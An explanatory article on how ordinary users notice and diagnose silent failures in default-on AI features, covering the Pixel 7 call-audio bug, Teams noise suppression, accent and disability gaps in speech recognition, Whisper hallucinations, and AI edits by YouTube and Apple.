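# How ordinary users detect and diagnose silent failures in default-on AI features

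## What a silent failure in a default-on AI feature is

A default-on AI feature runs unless the user finds the setting and turns it off. Phones, video-call programs and social networks contain many such features, which remove noise from calls, caption videos, crop photographs and summarise messages. All of them make mistakes. A mistake is a silent failure when the product delivers a wrong or missing result with no error message or other warning. The developer may not know about the failure, and repair then depends on users who have no access to the code and may never have heard of the feature.

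### The Pixel 7 case

Within weeks of Google launching the Pixel 7 Pro on October 6, 2022, some owners complained that the people they called could not hear the owners' children. PiunikaWeb (2022), a news site that follows bugs in consumer technology, collected the complaints on November 14. The owners' own voices came through, but their children's did not, and one owner reported the same problem with their wife's voice. A child who spoke in a deeper tone could be heard clearly. The failure occurred in WhatsApp and other calling apps. Some users reproduced it on a second Pixel 7 Pro, which made a single broken microphone an unlikely explanation. One parent called the phone "unusable" and told people with children to avoid it.

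On November 24 a Google Product Expert, one of the volunteers who answer questions on the company's forums, confirmed that the complaint had gone to the team for Meet, Google's video-calling app. By January 6, 2023 PiunikaWeb had no further news from Google, and complaints were still arriving. One user had found that a violin disappeared from a video call too. On June 13, seven months after the November article, Google (2023) published notes for its monthly Pixel software update. The audio items included a fix for an issue "occasionally causing some voices to be suppressed" in VOIP calls (calls carried over the internet) in certain apps. The fix applied to the Pixel 7, 7 Pro and 7a. The notes do not mention children or pitch, or name the component that Google changed.

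### The wrong switch

While owners waited, PiunikaWeb suggested turning off Clear Calling, a Pixel feature that uses machine learning to filter background noise, as a possible workaround and asked them to report whether it helped. This was a sensible guess because the symptom resembled excessive noise filtering, and Clear Calling was the only call-cleaning feature Google had advertised by name for the phone.

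The dates make that unlikely, though. On launch day, *Stay connected with the Pixel 7 and Pixel 7 Pro* (Eccles, 2022) said Clear Calling would arrive "in the coming months". Android Authority reported later that October that owners could try it by installing a test version of Android. *New Pixel Features Drop Today* (Brome, 2022) announced the general release on December 5, three weeks after the complaints had made the news. Even then, owners had to switch the feature on themselves, as Pocketables' *Enable Clear Calling on the Pixel 7* (2022) reported from its writer's own phone.

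Clear Calling also affects the wrong side of the call. Google's *New features have arrived for the Pixel family*, the announcement of the December release, describes it as enhancing "the other caller's voice", which is what the Pixel owner hears. The parents were complaining about what the other person heard. The feature may not apply to their type of call either. Google's current help page, *Turn on Clear Calling*, lists support in the Pixel's own Phone app from the Pixel 7 onwards, and in VOIP apps from the Pixel 10 onwards, except the 10a. A separate line adds some third-party apps on the Pixel 8 and 8 Pro. Neither line covers a WhatsApp call on a Pixel 7.

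Clear Calling is unlikely to have caused the fault in outgoing sound, because most owners did not yet have the feature and Google said it worked on incoming sound. It can't be ruled out, though. Some of the people complaining may have been running the test version, and the feature has evidently changed since 2022, since Google's help page now presents it as a way for other people to hear the phone's owner.

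A likelier explanation is the phone's default audio processing. An Android app that wants sound requests an "audio source" suited to a purpose, such as an internet call or a video recording. According to the Android Open Source Project's documentation, a file on the device sets the default processing for each source. One example it gives is a noise suppressor tuned to steady background noise for voice communication. The phone's manufacturer can edit this file, which users normally never see. This would explain how a phone can record a child clearly on video but lose the child's voice in a call. Marcel, who owns a different phone, the Fairphone 5, described this pattern in *Noise cancelling cuts out my kids voices in video calls*, and had already followed advice to turn off Clear Calling, with no effect.

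Google has not named the faulty part in the Pixel 7, and none of this identifies it. The users probably had the right kind of cause but the wrong component. That mistake could mislead an owner who followed the advice. If Clear Calling was already off or missing from the menu, and the person on the other end still could not hear a child, the owner might reasonably have concluded that noise filtering was not involved.

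### Naming what went wrong

A failure is silent when the user gets no warning of it. The Pixel's failure also happened to remove sound, but it counts as silent because the call stayed connected and nothing on the screen suggested a problem. A caption with a wrong word, or a summary that leaves out the one important message, is also a silent failure.

The Pixel failure was also uneven, meaning that it affected some users or groups much more often than others. The evidence for this is weaker than the anecdotes make it seem. The complaints show that children's voices vanished while an adult's came through on the same phone, sometimes in the same call. But they don't establish how many children were affected, or how often the problem affected adults with high voices who never thought to complain.

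To know that a result is wrong, someone must know the ground truth, which is what the correct result would have been. In a call, the ground truth is what the child said in the room. The parent hears the child but not what the phone transmits. The grandmother hears only the transmission, so she can't tell whether the phone is suppressing the child's voice or the child is too shy to speak. Software testers use the word "oracle" for a person or mechanism that can determine whether an output is right. Neither adult on the Pixel 7 call could act as an oracle alone, but they could together once somebody asked, "can't you hear her?"

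Engineers had terms for much of this long before phones had AI. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes the cause of a problem (a fault) from the incorrect internal state it produces (an error) and the moment the user receives incorrect service (a failure). It also classifies failures in several ways, two of which matter here.

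Avižienis and colleagues classify failures partly by detectability. Some systems check whether the service they deliver is correct. If a check catches a loss of service and issues a warning, the failure is signalled. If no warning comes, it is unsignalled. The checks can also go wrong, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real loss. A silent failure in a default-on feature is an unsignalled failure in this classification. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" to mean that a system delivers no service at all, as when a computer on a network stops sending messages. In most settings that is easier to detect, since people notice when everything stops.

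The other distinction is consistency. A failure is consistent when all users of a system perceive the same incorrect service, and inconsistent when they perceive different things, with some possibly receiving correct service. The Pixel failure was inconsistent, since one speaker came through and another did not. Calling a failure "uneven" is a stronger claim. An uneven failure follows some trait of the person, so the same people encounter it repeatedly while most others, quite possibly including the feature's developers, never do. An inconsistent failure can instead affect users at random, in which case everyone encounters it sooner or later.

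Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what a system is meant to do rather than by its written specification, because the specification can be wrong. A service can meet its specification and still be unacceptable to users, in which case the failure reveals a fault in the specification. They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". Noise suppression, which estimates which parts of a sound signal are speech and turns down the rest, can lead to such disputes because the sound of a violin is unwanted in a budget meeting but needed in a violin lesson.

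### Why it matters that the feature was already on

When a noise filter is on by default, users did not choose it and may not know it exists. If a voice goes missing, they are less likely to suspect the filter than someone who installed it and knows it is there.

*Expanding background noise suppression across platforms and scenarios* (Golestaneh, 2022) describes how Microsoft decided to turn on an AI feature for its customers by default. Teams, its meeting program with over 270 million active users, first offered machine-learning noise suppression as an option on Windows. In Microsoft's experiments, one-on-one calls grew longer, and complaints about background noise in the end-of-call survey fell by 32%. Because of these results, Microsoft turned the feature on by default on Windows, and it did the same on Mac and iOS after similar results there. Noise suppression became the most widely used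 AI feature in Teams.

These are good reasons, and the decision very likely improved calls for most callers. But the 32% counts complaints about background noise, which listeners make when too much sound gets through. If the filter removes a person's voice, the listener hears a quiet line and doesn't complain about noise. Average call length has a similar weakness, because a gain for most callers can hide a loss for a few. Golestaneh reports no results by type of speaker, so the published figures cannot show whether some voices fared worse.

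Microsoft did foresee that the default would be wrong for one group, music teachers, who need the sound that the filter removes. It therefore built a detector that alerts users when it identifies music, so that they can turn suppression off. Microsoft made suppression the default for education customers on Windows only after the detector was in place. In the terms of the 2004 taxonomy, Microsoft converted an unsignalled failure into a signalled one, which it could do only because it had thought of music beforehand.

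Defaults also change after people have stopped thinking about them. In April 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that the default mode on Windows would begin suppressing sounds far from the microphone for all headset users. That August, it extended machine-learning suppression to people who join a meeting by ordinary telephone, and notified administrators in *Noise suppression for dial-in participants in Teams audio conferences* (2025). This suppression is on by default, and only an administrator can turn it off. A person who dials in may have no idea that Teams is filtering the call, and has no setting to check.

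On average, people are more likely to end up with an option when it is the default. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared an opt-in version of a choice, where people had to act to get the option, with an opt-out version, where they had to act to avoid it. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), which means the two groups' averages differed by about two thirds of their pooled standard deviation, a measure of the spread between people. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised its uptake by 27 percentage points on average.

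Results varied widely around that average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and in two the default backfired. Chance in sampling accounted for only about 2% of the variation; the rest reflected real differences between studies. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, contrasts this spread with earlier researchers' description of default effects as "powerful and law-like". Defaults worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and better when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no clear sign that the effort needed to switch changed how well defaults worked, but they warn against reading much into this, because the studies seldom varied that effort. Independent coders had to judge the effort from descriptions of each study.

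Effort may be the most important factor for a phone's noise filter. People who read an opt-out donor form learn that they can opt out, but users cannot decline a filter buried in a device file if they never see it. The 27 points are therefore a poor forecast for any particular feature, and they probably understate how many people will leave a well-hidden one running.

### From failure to repair

When a developer's own tests miss a silent failure, several things usually have to happen before the developer fixes it. Someone encounters the failure, and that person or somebody nearby notices it, attributes it to a cause, tests that suspicion and reports it. Then the developer has to act. People do skip steps, and many complain without testing the cause they suspect, but a report that gives the wrong cause, or none, is easier to misroute or ignore.

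In the Pixel case, every step from noticing the failure to repairing it worked, though not very well. Families noticed the failure on ordinary calls because the person at the other end told them. They blamed noise filtering, correctly as far as anyone can tell, and some blamed Clear Calling. The deeper tone and the second phone served as tests. The reports went to a public forum and from there to the Meet team, although the failure also occurred in WhatsApp. An update to the phone's own software finally fixed it.

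Losses along such a chain multiply. Suppose 10,000 families encounter a failure, and half of those remaining complete each of the next four steps: noticing, attributing, testing and reporting. The developer then receives 625 reports. If only one family in five completes each step, the developer receives 16. These shares are invented, but they show why a handful of complaints is weak evidence that a failure is rare. On the Fairphone forum, one owner passed on a request from the company's support staff for everyone affected to email them, so that the company could see how many there were.

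A report can also reach the right people without getting the user a fix. In *Voice is being muted in certain condition during video calls*, a thread on Asus's forum, the owner of a phone bought in August 2022 described the same problem with a four-year-old daughter's voice. The owner suspected built-in noise cancellation but could find no setting for it. A community manager eventually closed the thread for inactivity. Fairphone's customers got further. Alberto, another owner in *Noise cancelling cuts out my kids voices in video calls*, posted the company's emails to him. Its technicians had reproduced the fault and needed no more recordings from him, but they did not know how long a solution would take. The emails also said that, as a smaller team, they would not be sending further updates, and advised him to keep the phone's software current and check the release notes.

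## Why a speech feature fails for some speakers and not others

A speaker's voice can pass through five stages before it becomes a caption: a microphone, noise suppression, a detector that marks where speech starts and stops, a recogniser that turns sound into words, and a language model that favours likely sentences. A call without captions needs only the first two or three. Products order the stages differently, and many recent recognisers have a language model built in. In every case, each stage works with what the previous one passed on, so the recogniser can't recover a word that noise suppression has already deleted.

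At most stages, developers trade one error against another. A suppressor that removes more noise tends to remove more speech as well, and a detector that responds sooner cuts more people off. Developers choose the balance by testing on recordings, so the settings suit the people in those recordings better than they suit somebody who sounds very different.

### The microphone

The microphone converts air pressure into a stream of numbers, 16,000 per second in most of the systems described below. This stage uses no AI, but it already works better for some voices than others. A child across the room, or an adult with a weak voice, produces a faint signal close to the level of the background noise. In *The Voice on the Line*, Zolkepli (2026) trained models to pick out a single caller's voice for call centres. When the recording level was more than 45 decibels below the loudest sound the recording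 could hold, every model removed most of the caller's voice.

In a phone call, a codec also compresses the sound for transmission. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 studies, cites evidence that telephone codecs degrade women's speech more than men's. The listener hears a faint or muffled voice, but the speaker's screen shows no sign of either problem.

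### How a mask deletes speech

A noise suppressor takes in the microphone's signal and puts out a cleaner one. It first cuts the sound into short overlapping frames, often 20 milliseconds long, and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. This gives a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. Every cell of the grid holds a mixture:

X(t, f) = S(t, f) + N(t, f)

Here X is the sound at time t and frequency f, S is the speech in it and N is everything else. The suppressor has only X. A neural network estimates how much of each cell is speech and assigns the cell a number between 0 and 1. Engineers call the full set of these numbers a mask, M. The suppressor multiplies each cell by its number and turns the grid back into sound:

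estimated speech(t, f) = M(t, f) × X(t, f)

Suppose a cell has a strength of 0.8. A mask value of 0.95 reduces it to 0.76, which nobody notices. A value of 0.05 reduces it to 0.04, which is 26 decibels quieter than the original. Speech that the network scores as noise disappears just as the hum of a fan does. The multiplication raises no error, because silence is a valid result, so the speaker sees a normal call screen while the listener hears a gap. Some systems, including Zolkepli's, use a more complicated mask that also shifts the timing of the waves in each cell, but speech can vanish in the same way.

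The mask values depend on training. Developers mix clean speech with recorded noise so that they know the correct value for every cell. They then adjust the network until its output is close to the clean speech. Training doesn't cover voices or situations that are missing from these recordings.

Zolkepli ran into this with his isolators. An isolator keeps only the main speaker's voice, whereas a noise suppressor aims to keep every voice. On clean recordings of callers who were alone on the line, one version removed 23% of the caller's first three seconds of speech, meaning that it made that share at least 20 decibels quieter. Supplying a sample of the caller's voice in advance only reduced the loss to 17%. The loss occurred because none of the training examples began with someone already talking. The model removed 38% of the first three seconds when a test recording opened in mid-speech,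 but only 6% when the caller began two seconds in. Most of the loss at the start went away after Zolkepli cut some training examples out of longer calls, so that they could begin in mid-sentence.

That experiment concerned the timing of speech, not the kind of voice, but it is still good evidence for the mechanism because new training examples changed what the mask removed. An isolator working as intended would also remove the voice of a child sitting next to a parent. On the Pixel 7, though, a child who used a deeper tone could be heard, which suggests that the sound of the voice mattered.

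### When the speaker seems to have finished

The next stage identifies which parts of the sound contain speech. In a voice assistant, a component called an endpointer also estimates when the user has finished speaking, from cues such as the length of the silence since the last word. Waiting too long makes the assistant feel slow, but acting too soon makes it answer an unfinished question.

Endpointers rely on pause lengths typical of adult conversation. Lin and colleagues point out that endpointers cut off people who pause mid-sentence for cognitive reasons, and that software that works out who is speaking can merge children with other talkers or drop them. These failures occur even if the recogniser would have got every word right.

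Speech features often fail for people who stutter. A stutter can include blocks, in which the person is trying to talk but no sound comes, and a block can leave a silence as long as the one that follows a finished request. In 2022 a team at Apple surveyed 61 people who stutter and collected voice commands and dictation from 91, many of whom had taken the survey. Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* that 57 of the 61 said friends and close contacts always or usually understood them. A consumer speech system did much worse, and for people with more marked stutters it could cut off over 20% of what they recorded.

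The team then adjusted the endpointer and the recogniser, and added a step that removes repetitions from the transcript. Cut-offs fell by 79.1%, enough to reduce 20 cut-offs in every 100 requests to about four. For participants with moderate to severe stutters, the share of words transcribed wrongly fell from 25.4% to 9.9%. The speakers had not changed, so much of the original failure must have come from how the system was set up. Waiting longer for speakers to finish does make the assistant slower to reply to everyone.

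How software splits audio into segments can greatly affect accuracy, even for fluent speakers. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) recorded 156 people acting out customer-service calls and ran the audio through 12 recognisers. OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 got 10.7% of the words wrong when people had marked the segments by hand, 15.0% with one widely used automatic detector and 42.9% when the software cut the audio every 30 seconds. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B stayed near 8% in all three conditions, so not every recogniser has this weakness.

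### Counting the recogniser's mistakes

A speech recogniser trained mostly on one way of speaking makes fairly predictable mistakes with others. A speaker who pronounces "pen" like "pin" may get "pin" on the screen, and "caught" may come out as "cot". In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) looked for errors of this kind by testing four commercial recognisers on word lists in 2022. Everyone read similar material, so differences in vocabulary and grammar could not explain the results, and pronunciation was the likely cause. With only four speakers in each of four ethnic groups, the study is better evidence for how the errors arise than for how common they are.

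Researchers usually measure recognisers by word error rate. They compare the transcript with what the person said, count the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I), and divide by the number of words spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If someone dictates "please call my sister at nine and ask for Ruth" and the screen shows "please call up my sister at five and ask Ruth", the recogniser has inserted "up", substituted "five" for "nine" and deleted "for". Three errors in ten words give a word error rate of 30%. All three count equally, although only one gets the time wrong. The rate can exceed 100% because nothing limits the number of inserted words. In *Arabic Little STT* (2025), a test on Arabic-speaking children, the smallest version of Whisper reached 415% and Whisper Large v3 reached 66%.

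Published error rates are usually averages over many speakers. Suppose 95% of speakers have an error rate of 5%, the other 5% have a rate of 35%, and everyone says the same number of words. The overall rate is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 35% = 4.75% + 1.75% = 6.5%

A speech recogniser with a low average error rate can work well for 19 people out of 20 but get roughly every third word wrong for the twentieth. An update can lower the average while raising that person's error rate. If the error rate drops to 4% for the majority and climbs to 45% for the minority, the overall rate falls to 6.05%.

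Something close to this happened in Dutch. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a recogniser on adult native speakers and tested it on children, teenagers, older adults and non-native speakers. Adding altered copies of the training speech cut the average error across these groups from 44.6% to 39.3%. On text read aloud, native children improved from 41.6% to 35.0%, but non-native adults went from 57.2% to 57.5%. (They did gain when talking to a machine.)

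### Who gets more errors

In the best-known measurement, from 2020, Koenecke and colleagues ran recordings of 73 Black and 42 white speakers from five US cities through five commercial recognisers. Scott and colleagues recount that the average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the words themselves were again not the cause. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports a figure closer to what a user experiences. At least half the words were wrong in over 20% of the samples from Black speakers, compared with fewer than 2% of those from white speakers.

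Recognisers have improved a lot since then. The call-centre recordings that Beck and colleagues made cover 14 English accents, with 10 to 16 speakers each, under comparable recording conditions. None of the audio was public before, which makes it unlikely that the recognisers had trained on it. These are the word error rates for seven of the accents, in per cent:

| Accent | Average of 12 models | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Whisper Large v2 | Whisper Large v3 |
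|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 8.1 |
| General US | 7.1 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| African American Vernacular | 10.1 | 7.2 | 14.6 | 15.3 |
| Mexican | 12.2 | 9.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 |
| Indian | 13.9 | 10.3 | 33.0 | 11.9 |
| Scottish | 14.1 | 11.1 | 17.4 | 17.3 |
| Singaporean | 14.8 | 10.9 | 15.9 | 18.0 |

These error rates are far below those of 2020, though the recordings are too different for a direct comparison. The models still made about 40% more errors on speakers of African American Vernacular English than on General US speakers, and twice as many on Singaporeans. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, the most accurate model overall, beat the average model on every accent in the table, but the proportional gaps between its error rates for different accents were about as wide.

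The two Whisper columns show that an update can lower the average error rate while raising it for some accents. Version 3 had a slightly lower average than version 2 across all 14 accents (15.0% against 16.0%) and cut errors on Indian English by nearly two thirds, but it did worse on Mexican and Singaporean English. With so few speakers per accent, differences of a point or less mean little.

Newer speech recognisers have not consistently narrowed the gaps between accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, it measured how far the worst-served accent lagged behind a standard one. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the sets and shrank significantly over time in only two of them. In the worst case, one accent's error rate rose by 65 points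 from one recogniser to the next. Using the worst-served accent makes the gaps larger than most speakers with an accent would experience, but it is less likely to explain why most gaps did not shrink significantly. A likely reason is that developers seldom test for accent, since only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their technical reports took any account of it. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), which uses new recordings of six accents, also found substantial gaps in recent models.

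Systems that answer speech directly with speech are also less accurate for some accents. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken comprehension questions correctly in General American voices and 88.1% in Mandarin-accented ones. Another company's system had a gap of 4.8 points. The test used synthetic voices, which let the same text be read in different accents but may not match how people really speak. If such a product shows no transcript, a user who gets a strange answer has no text to check.

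Disordered speech produces the widest gaps. Dysarthria is a group of conditions in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech slurred, slow or imprecise. Alsayegh and Masood (2026), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services in September 2025 on 732 utterances from eight people with dysarthria. The services' error rates ranged from 0.9% to 7.6% for the two people with mild dysarthria and from 51.8% to 68.8% for the four with severe dysarthria. Four of the services were general-purpose language models that accept sound. They did no better than ordinary recognisers on severe dysarthria, though they might have been expected to use context to work out unclear words. Eight speakers are too few to predict how well the services will work for any one person, and even within the severe group the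 average error rate ranged from 49.3% for one man to 77.5% for another.

Error rates for children's speech vary widely between recognisers. *KIRA* (2026) compared seven on MyST, a public collection of children's speech. Whisper Large v3 had an error rate of 38.1%, and Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 1.1B had 13.9%. Further training reduced Parakeet's rate to 8.8%, so training on the right recordings can substantially reduce errors. Error rates also tend to be higher for younger children. In *Can Layer-wise SSL Features Improve Zero-Shot ASR Performance for Children's Speech?* (2025), a recogniser without the paper's improvements got 27.4% of words wrong for ages 4 to 6 and 7.1% for ages 10 to 13.

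There is strong evidence that speech recognition is more accurate for some speakers than for others. Different laboratories have found gaps with different speakers and recognisers, checking the results against reliable transcripts. The size of the gap is much less certain because it varies with the recordings and the product.

### The thinner evidence on noise suppression

Noise suppressors are harder to evaluate than speech recognisers because they output sound rather than text. To score one, researchers need a clean recording of the same speech, a panel of listeners or a speech recogniser, and a recogniser adds its own bias to the score.

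The most detailed comparison by gender found that speech enhancement algorithms handled some speech sounds better in women's voices than in men's. In *Evaluating Multichannel Speech Enhancement Algorithms at the Phoneme Scale Across Genders*, Monir, Magron and Serizel (2025) ran audiobook readings by men and women through three algorithms in a simulated hearing aid with four microphones. Over whole utterances, the algorithms removed noise about equally well for both (p = 0.07). Differences appeared in phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words. When speech and noise started out equally loud, the algorithms left women's consonants 17.2 decibels above the remaining noise and men's 14.4. For vowels, the figures were 17.0 and 14.1. The algorithms also distorted men's plosives, the short bursts in sounds like "p" and "t", more than women's.

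After noise suppression, speech recognisers got 31.6% of the men's words wrong and 27.2% of the women's. Monir and colleagues give no error rates for the same speech before suppression, so the recognisers may account for part of that gap. Men even scored better on one measure of intelligibility, except in the loudest noise. The study gives good reason to check suppressors sound by sound, because results for whole utterances can hide a difference between groups. But it is weak evidence that suppressors in general work less well for men, and it was not designed to test children.

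Cleaning up a recording can also remove information from the speech. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (de Groot, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods of cleaning recordings of people with dysarthria. Listeners heard only single words and generally rated the cleaned versions as better. Whisper also mostly did better on cleaned single words, but it did worse on cleaned sentences. The share of characters it got wrong in sentences rose from 22.7% to between 38.2% and 40.9% for speakers with dysarthria, while it barely moved from 1.3% for typical speakers. The study does not show whether listeners would have noticed the damage to sentences.

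The evidence on children is weaker still. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026) reports tests on cleaned-up recordings from inside MRI scanners. After one kind of cleaning, a recogniser got 33.3% of words wrong for children aged about 7 or 8, against 8.3% for adults. But the tests included only three adults, the groups differed in more than age, and the gap combines the effects of the cleaning and the recogniser.

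Zolkepli measured the trade-off between deleting speech and letting noise through. On calls with a single speaker, his voice isolator changed a speech recogniser's transcript by 5.6% compared with unprocessed audio. A commercial noise remover, which keeps every voice, changed it by only 2.1%, but in another test it let through 64.2 words a minute of other people's speech. A developer who wants quiet calls therefore has a reason to accept some damage to the speaker's own speech.

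The mask could plausibly explain complaints like those about the Pixel 7, but none of these studies tested a phone's filter on a child's voice or measured how often the problem occurs.

### Fluent text that nobody spoke

In the last stage, a language model turns the possible words into a sentence. The sound often fits several wordings, and the model picks the most likely one, such as "ask for Ruth" rather than "ask four roof". This helps most speakers most of the time. In Whisper, the part that produces the text is a language model guided by the sound. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains that the model still produces likely text when there is little or no speech to guide it. For example, "Thank you for watching" can appear in the transcript of background music.

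Long pauses give a speech recognizer more chances to invent text, and aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, can cause long pauses. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection, through Whisper. By Zolkepli's account, roughly 1% of the transcripts (about 130) contained whole phrases or sentences that were nowhere in the audio. About 38% of these inventions (about 50) were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that inventions were disproportionately common for people with speech impairments such as aphasia, especially around longer silences. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports that a modified Whisper later produced no harmful inventions on the same recordings, but got stuck repeating itself on ten of them.

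The problem has persisted since that study. In Zolkepli's 2026 tests, Whisper Large v3 produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of empty-room sound and 97.0% of 600 music clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the rate was 40.3% for inputs without speech. The rate depends heavily on which sounds researchers test and on whether they count a lone full stop as text. Developers can also avoid sending silence to Whisper. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes a system that first identifies who is speaking, then transcribes only the parts with speech, with error rates of 12% for adults and 18% for children aged 3 to 5.

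Training a speech recogniser to output nothing during silence can make it delete real speech. One Malay version of Whisper, whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training, produced words for only 16.7% of silent clips. But it recovered just 41.1% of phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 69.8% for the original, and returned no text for 58.0% of clips in which a word or sound was repeated. Zolkepli built those clips artificially and did not test people who stutter, though they seem the obvious group to worry about. He got better results by training on both silence and synthetic recordings of the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The resulting model produced words for only 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases.

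Invented text is harder to spot than garbled text because readers often have only the text to go by. Suppose a speaker says, "Please call my sister at nine and ask for Ruth." The transcript "Please cold my cistern at nine and ask four roof" has four wrong words out of ten, an error rate of 40%, and any reader can tell that something went wrong and ask again. "Please call my sister at five and ask for Ruth" has an error rate of only 10%, but it reads perfectly, so the reader calls at the wrong time.

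The same applies to a whole invented sentence, which barely changes the word error rate. Ten invented words add one percentage point to the rate for a thousand-word speech. If nobody spoke, the rate is undefined, because it is calculated by dividing by the number of words spoken. *Calm-Whisper* argues that inventions during speech are less of a problem because reviewers can recognise and remove most of them. That may be true of reviewers who have the recording and time to check it, but people who read live captions because they can't hear the speaker have neither.

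Other failures at this stage are easier to see. On severely dysarthric speech in Alsayegh and Masood's test, OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes switched to another language, and two Deepgram services returned nothing for 14 utterances. Nobody would mistake those transcripts for correct ones. Dictation software can also highlight words the recogniser has low confidence in, as Lea and colleagues describe. That helps only when a wrong word gets a low confidence score, and a wrong guess that reads fluently may well get a high one.

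## What lets a person notice that something is wrong

To notice a silent failure, a person needs to see or hear the output and have something to check it against. It also helps to know that software has altered the result and to encounter the failure often enough to see a pattern. Few people have all of these advantages. In many products, one person receives the output and someone else knows what it should be.

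### Who gets the output and who can check it

The Pixel 7 calls split the evidence in this way, and so do other features:

| Person | Gets the output? | What they can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Parent on a call | No | The child's voice in the room |
| Grandmother on the same call | Yes | Her memory of how the child sounds |
| Deaf reader of live captions | Yes | Context, lip movements, a hearing person |
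| Blind user of an image description | Yes | Touch, sound, memory, a sighted person |
| Maker of a video that a website retouches | Yes, on watching it again | The original file |
| Viewer of that video | Yes | Usually nothing |
| Phone owner reading a summary of news alerts | Yes | The full alerts, one tap away |
| Publisher of the news | No | The articles it published |

In 2025 YouTube retouched some of its users' videos. Viewers were the first to notice, some as early as June, that faces and hair in certain Shorts, YouTube's short videos, looked too clean to be real (Tubefilter, 2025). They suspected AI but, unlike the people who had made the videos, had no untouched copy to prove it.

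Rick Beato, whose music channel has over five million subscribers, thought his hair looked strange in a recent post. He could barely tell the difference and wondered whether he was imagining it, according to QOSHE's partial copy of a BBC article, *How YouTube's secret AI edits could bend reality* (2025). His friend Rhett Shull found the same oddities in his own posts. Shull then showed that one of his videos looked different on YouTube than on Instagram, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025). This was good evidence because both copies came from the same original. On August 20, YouTube confirmed that it was using machine learning to "unblur, denoise, and improve clarity" in selected Shorts, according to PPC Land's *YouTube secretly uses AI to enhance videos without creator consent* (2025).

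The change was obvious to Mr. Bravo, an artist quoted in The Atlantic's *YouTube's Sneaky AI 'Experiment'* (2025), who runs his videos through a VCR to give them the grainy look of the 1980s. A filter that removes grain destroys that effect. Only the person who made a video knew whether its grain was deliberate. YouTube regarded the processing as an improvement, and someone who had filmed in poor light might have agreed.

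YouTube has since made such changes easier to check. Its help page, *Video & audio quality enhancements*, now tells creators that YouTube may enhance their videos automatically and that they can opt out for future uploads. When YouTube has used AI to raise a video's resolution, viewers can switch back to the original resolution, which lets them make some of the comparison that Shull had to arrange for himself.

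Apple's notification summaries were harder for the affected party to check. They were part of Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, and condensed several alerts into one. In December 2024, the week the software launched in the UK, a summary of BBC News alerts included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple and noted that the summary's other two items, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate.

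The BBC knew what it had published but could not see how Apple's software summarized it. The phone wrote each summary from whatever alerts had arrived, so most people's summaries were probably unique, as the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* explains. Editors could not look up the false version, so someone who had received it had to notice the mistake and report it.

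Recipients could check a summary by opening the alerts, but most headlines give them no reason to. The Littler summary appeared on the day of the final, before he had played. Darts fans would have spotted the mistake at once, while other people learned a false result. Another summary that day said that "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" had come out as gay. It apparently garbled a story about the Brazilian player Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, and anyone who knew that Nadal is Spanish had reason to doubt it. The errors that became public were therefore probably those that contradicted what many people already knew. A false summary about an obscure company would have been much less likely to attract attention.

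These summaries were not yet on by default. Users of iOS 18.1 and 18.2 had to accept Apple Intelligence before it ran, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 18.3 automatically enables Apple Intelligence for users, requires opt-out to disable*. In iOS 18.3, Apple turned it on by default for everyone with a suitable phone and suspended summaries of news. The people who received the false headlines had therefore agreed to some AI on their phones, and a small icon marked each summary, so they had more warning that AI was involved than later users did.

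### Checking without sight or sound

People are not good at catching mistakes in a message they dictated if they have to check it by ear, even though they know what they said. In the first of four studies in *Identifying speech input errors through audio-only interaction* (Hong and Findlater, 2018), participants in a laboratory listened to a synthetic voice reading out text from a speech recogniser and missed over half of the recogniser's errors. The voice spoke at 200 words a minute, according to a later study, *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024).

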